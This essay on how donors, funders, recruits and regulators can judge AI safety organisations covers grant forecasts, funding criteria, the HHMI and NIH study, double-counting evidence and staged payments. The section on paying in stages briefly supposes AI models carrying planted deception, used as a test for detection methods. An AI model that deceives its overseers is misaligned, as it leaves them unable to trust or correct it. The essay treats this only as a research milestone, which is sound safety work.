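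In 2025 another analyst tried to create a "GiveWell for AI safety". GiveWell can estimate how many deaths a malaria charity prevents, but no comparable estimate exists for the catastrophes a safety group prevents. The analyst spent about 20 hours on the problem, found more than 50 organisations, and sorted them by how they hoped to reduce the danger. Some were developing checks to stop companies from releasing unsafe systems, while others were trying to make the systems safer. The analyst narrowed the list to six nonprofits that were working on superintelligence safety and seeking donations, but was very unsure how to rank them.

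Small donors to such groups also have to consider why larger funders haven't already paid. A funder may have refused because an expert found a serious flaw, or the group may never have applied. Timaeus, which studies how AI models develop during training, got its first money through a crowdfunding site several months before Open Philanthropy supported it. A donor can ask a group which funders have turned it down and what reasons they gave.

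### Forecasting what a grant will achieve

In 2026 FutureSearch used an AI forecaster to compare 18 funding proposals. For each one, it estimated the chance that by the end of 2028 some named outsider would take a costly, publicly documented action that relied on the applicant's new work. It made separate estimates for what would happen if a donor gave nothing, part of the requested amount or all of it.

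Comparing the forecasts with and without the donor's money is meant to isolate the effect of that money. Funded projects often succeed partly because funders choose good ones, so simply comparing them with unfunded projects would overstate the money's effect. The forecast without the donation also accounts for other donors stepping in.

The table shows six of the proposals. The last column divides the gain by the amount requested.

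| Proposal | Outcome to forecast | Amount requested | Chance without and with full grant | Gain per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US sign its statements | $1 million | 39%, 70% | 3.1 points |
| Palisade Research | Two US congressional hearings or government publications cite its findings | $1.13 million | 40%, 59% | 1.7 points |
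| Abram Demski's Understanding Trust | Two safety groups adopt his research | $144,000 | 22%, 33% | 7.6 points |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two of its results | $50,000 | 16%, 26% | 20 points |
| Forethought | Two official policy documents cite its research as a basis for action | $2.9 million | 12%, 21% | 0.3 points |
| Timaeus | Two outside safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46%, 49% | 0.5 points |

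ControlAI has the largest total gain, but AI Safety Camp has by far the largest gain per dollar. Neither ranking is enough to decide where to give, because 250 signatures and two adopted research results may differ greatly in value. FutureSearch also chose the outcomes, and if it had chosen 100 signatures instead of 250, ControlAI's figures would have been different.

The employee who presented these forecasts warns that they do not assess the applicants, and that the research can miss problems that hardly affect the chosen outcome. FutureSearch sells the forecasting tool. Nobody can fully check the forecasts until the end of 2028, but they are specific enough to be proved wrong, and a donor can save them now and compare them with what happens.

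Even perfect forecasts of this kind would be weak evidence that the research is moving toward the organisation's goal. MIRI would have done well on a similar test in 2017, when it received a much larger grant from Open Philanthropy, whose advisers still had doubts about the work's relevance.

### Written criteria and informal judgement

In 2025 the director of an advocacy group in Washington accused the main AI safety funders of using no formal criteria. He was not neutral, since several of them had just declined to fund his group, but he published their replies. None included a score or a benchmark, and he could not tell what his group would have had to do to get funded.

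He had helped run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which applicants could see beforehand how many points each result was worth. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to three for enrolling people in health insurance. He wanted AI safety funders to publish similar scales, though they could still overrule the total if they wrote down why.

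One funder told the director that cost-effectiveness was very hard to estimate correctly in this field, so grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best qualitative judgement. Another feared that if funders gave points for meetings with Congress, groups would schedule hundreds of useless ones. The director replied that funders could also score the quality of the meetings. This would help, but the scales he had used before worked partly because they could count apartments, which are much closer to the goal of housing people than meetings are to the goal of preventing a catastrophe.

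The charge is also too strong to apply to every funder. ARM Fund publishes its criteria, which include an applicant's record and a clear account of how the work would reduce risk. One manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers can add their own scores, and the fund approves the application if the average exceeds a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. But applicants can't work out their score in advance, because the criteria have no fixed weights.

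Averaging also fits poorly with hits-based giving. Suppose the threshold is 2.8. A proposal that three managers each score at 3 gets funded, but one with scores of 5, 5 and −2 averages 2.7 and does not. If the best opportunities look brilliant to some people and misguided to others, the fund will tend to miss them. This is roughly why Karnofsky wanted as few people as possible to make each decision. But the manager who gave −2 may have noticed a danger that the others missed.

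Research in psychology gives some support to formal rules. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions, such as diagnoses, with predictions from fixed formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. But researchers could usually build those formulas from many earlier cases with known outcomes, and nobody has such a record for groups trying to make superintelligence safe.

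Funders can get much of the benefit of a precise formula without having one. They can score honesty, competence and direction separately before giving an overall verdict, and record why the verdict differs from what the scores suggest. They would then know if they kept funding groups they had scored low on direction.

### Funding people or projects

Funders also have to decide how closely to supervise a group after choosing it. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared two ways of funding life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appoints people for several years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds specific projects with agreed results, reviews them at shorter intervals and is less forgiving of failure when deciding on renewals.

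The economists tracked the work of 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed from 1993 to 1995, following it through 2006, according to the Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009), a science blog. The comparison group was NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The economists gave more weight to scientists in this group whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI scientists, then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

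HHMI's scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison suggested they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more failures, meaning papers cited less than the scientist's least-cited work from before the appointment. Their research moved into newer topics too.

The results are hard to interpret mainly because HHMI tries to choose scientists who are about to do outstanding work. The economists could match scientists on their past papers but not on whatever promise HHMI's reviewers saw in them. They argue that the extra failures count against selection as the explanation, because scientists who were simply getting better should have failed less often. But total output rose by 39%, so the share of papers that failed hardly changed. The extra failures may partly reflect scientists writing more papers of every kind.

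HHMI also gave its scientists generous funding, so they may have done better because of the money as well as the freedom. The prestige of the appointment probably brought them extra citations, but Azoulay's later work found that this effect was small and brief. The study is good evidence that patient funding can work for excellent scientists, but weaker evidence of how much of the gain comes from patience.

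The HHMI evidence is also of little use for judging unproven groups, because HHMI chose people with outstanding records. It still reviewed them periodically, so a new AI safety group that asks for ten years of money and no reviews is asking for more trust than HHMI gave to some of the best biologists in the United States.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Counting a founder's fame more than once can badly distort a funder's judgement, whatever method the funder uses. Suppose a funder initially gives a laboratory a 10% chance of being on track, and the founder's fame, the laboratory's high valuation and its press coverage each have a likelihood ratio of 3. If the funder treats these as independent, the probability rises to 75% (odds of 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3). If the investors and journalists were reacting only to the fame, it should rise to 25% (odds of 1/9 × 3 = 1/3).

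The truth is often in between, since the investors may have learned a little from talking to the team. An outsider should therefore ask how much more likely the valuation is if the laboratory is on track, given that the founder is already famous. Suppose that, among laboratories with famous founders, 60% of those on track would get such a valuation and 50% of the others would. The valuation then has a ratio of 1.2, not 3. If the newspapers would have praised the laboratory anyway, the probability that it is on track is about 29%.

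Outsiders can make the same mistake with bad news. A laboratory with a policy of secrecy will publish no papers, release no products and announce no milestones. If each absence alone would halve the odds, counting all three separately reduces a 10% chance to 1.4%, while counting them once, as results of a single policy, reduces it to 5%.

Some of Karnofsky's criticisms of the Singularity Institute may also have shared a cause. Inexperienced management could explain the theft, the vague goals and the low output. Muehlhauser's account suggests that it explained much of this, and a new director could fix the management. The institute's untested theory was a separate problem that better management would not solve.

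Repeating a criticism does not make it stronger. One commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* thought most of Karnofsky's points about the organisation had already been circulating on the forum. Readers who had already taken those points into account should have changed their minds only in response to what was new in the post.

### Paying in stages

A funder who is still unsure can pay for part of the work and wait for more evidence. Suppose a group has a 5% chance of being on track, success is worth 100, and the whole project costs 10. Paying for everything at once brings an average benefit of 5, so the funder loses 5 on average.

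Now suppose the funder pays 2 at first, and the remaining 8 only if the group meets a milestone. Of the groups that are on track, 80% will meet it, as will 20% of the others. The result is easiest to follow for 100 such groups:

| | On track | Not on track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that get the first payment of 2 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Groups that meet the milestone and get the other 8 | 4 | 19 | 23 |

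The funder spends 200 on the first payments and 184 on the second, or 384 altogether. Four groups succeed, which is worth 400, so the funder gains 16, or 0.16 per group, instead of losing 5 per group.

The second payment is a sensible bet for groups that meet the milestone, even though most of them will still fail. Meeting the milestone raises the chance that a group is on track from 5% to about 17%. At that point the funder needs only an 8% chance, because the second payment costs 8 and success is worth 100. Missing the milestone lowers the chance to 1.3%.

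The drawback is that the funder drops one good group in five. This may be hard to defend when a group that missed its milestone later succeeds with someone else's money. With an easier milestone, the funder would keep more good groups but also more bad ones.

The calculation assumes that the funder knows the two pass rates, that every on-track group succeeds if it gets all the money, and that stopping to check costs nothing. The gain is so slight that small errors matter. It disappears if just over 22% of the groups that are not on track meet the milestone, which could easily happen once groups know that most of their money depends on meeting it.

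Staging may also lead groups to choose safer approaches that show results early but have less chance of reaching the final goal. The comparison of HHMI and the NIH gives some reason to worry about this. If it lowered the share of groups on track from 5% to 4%, the average gain of 0.16 would become a loss of about 0.6.

A funder can reduce the problem by making the first stage long enough for the group to try another approach if one fails. The milestone can also be a test that would expose a flaw in the idea, such as checking whether a method detects deception that outsiders have planted in a model. The group would have less reason to avoid risky ideas if the funder promised to consider a new proposal after an honest and informative failure.

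### What a funder, a recruit and a regulator should ask

How sure each of these judges needs to be depends on the harm that each mistake would do. The required probability is:

harm of wrongly going ahead ÷ (harm of wrongly going ahead + harm of wrongly holding back)

The table applies this to three decisions. The funder's figures come from the grant that costs 10 and could bring a benefit of 100. The other figures are illustrations, since recruits and regulators will weigh the harms differently.

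| | Harm of wrongly going ahead | Harm of wrongly holding back | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder paying for a whole project | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Recruit joining for several years | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Regulator permitting a system that could do irreversible harm | 99 | 1 | 99% |

The regulator also needs to estimate how likely the group's next step is to be safe, whereas a funder or recruit needs to estimate how likely the group is to be on track to reach its goal. A group that is unlikely ever to build a safe superintelligence might still be able to run its current system safely, and a group with a promising approach might be unable to do so.

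These thresholds determine whether a mistake in combining the evidence matters. The funder would support the laboratory with the famous founder whether its chance of being on track was 25% or 75%. But counting the fame three times would lead the recruit to take the job instead of declining it.

A funder can ask:

- Which result would make the group abandon its approach, and when will it know?
- What would happen to the work without this grant, and who else has refused to pay for it?
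- Which pieces of favourable evidence would remain if nobody had heard of the founders?
- Can the first payment buy a useful test?

A recruit can often learn things that a small donor can't, but may have to ask before accepting the job:

- What have the last few people to leave said about the research, and are they free to criticise it? In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and had threatened their shares if they refused.
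- Will the recruit be allowed to know what colleagues are working on?
- If the main approach fails after two years, what skills or published work will the recruit have to take elsewhere?

A regulator has the power to demand evidence, so it should ask for more than the developer has chosen to publish:

- What is the worst thing this system could do, and could anyone reverse it?
- Who outside the company has tested the safeguards, and what couldn't they examine?
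- Would an unsafe system have failed the same tests?
- Which finding would make the developer stop, and who has the authority to stop it if the developer carries on?
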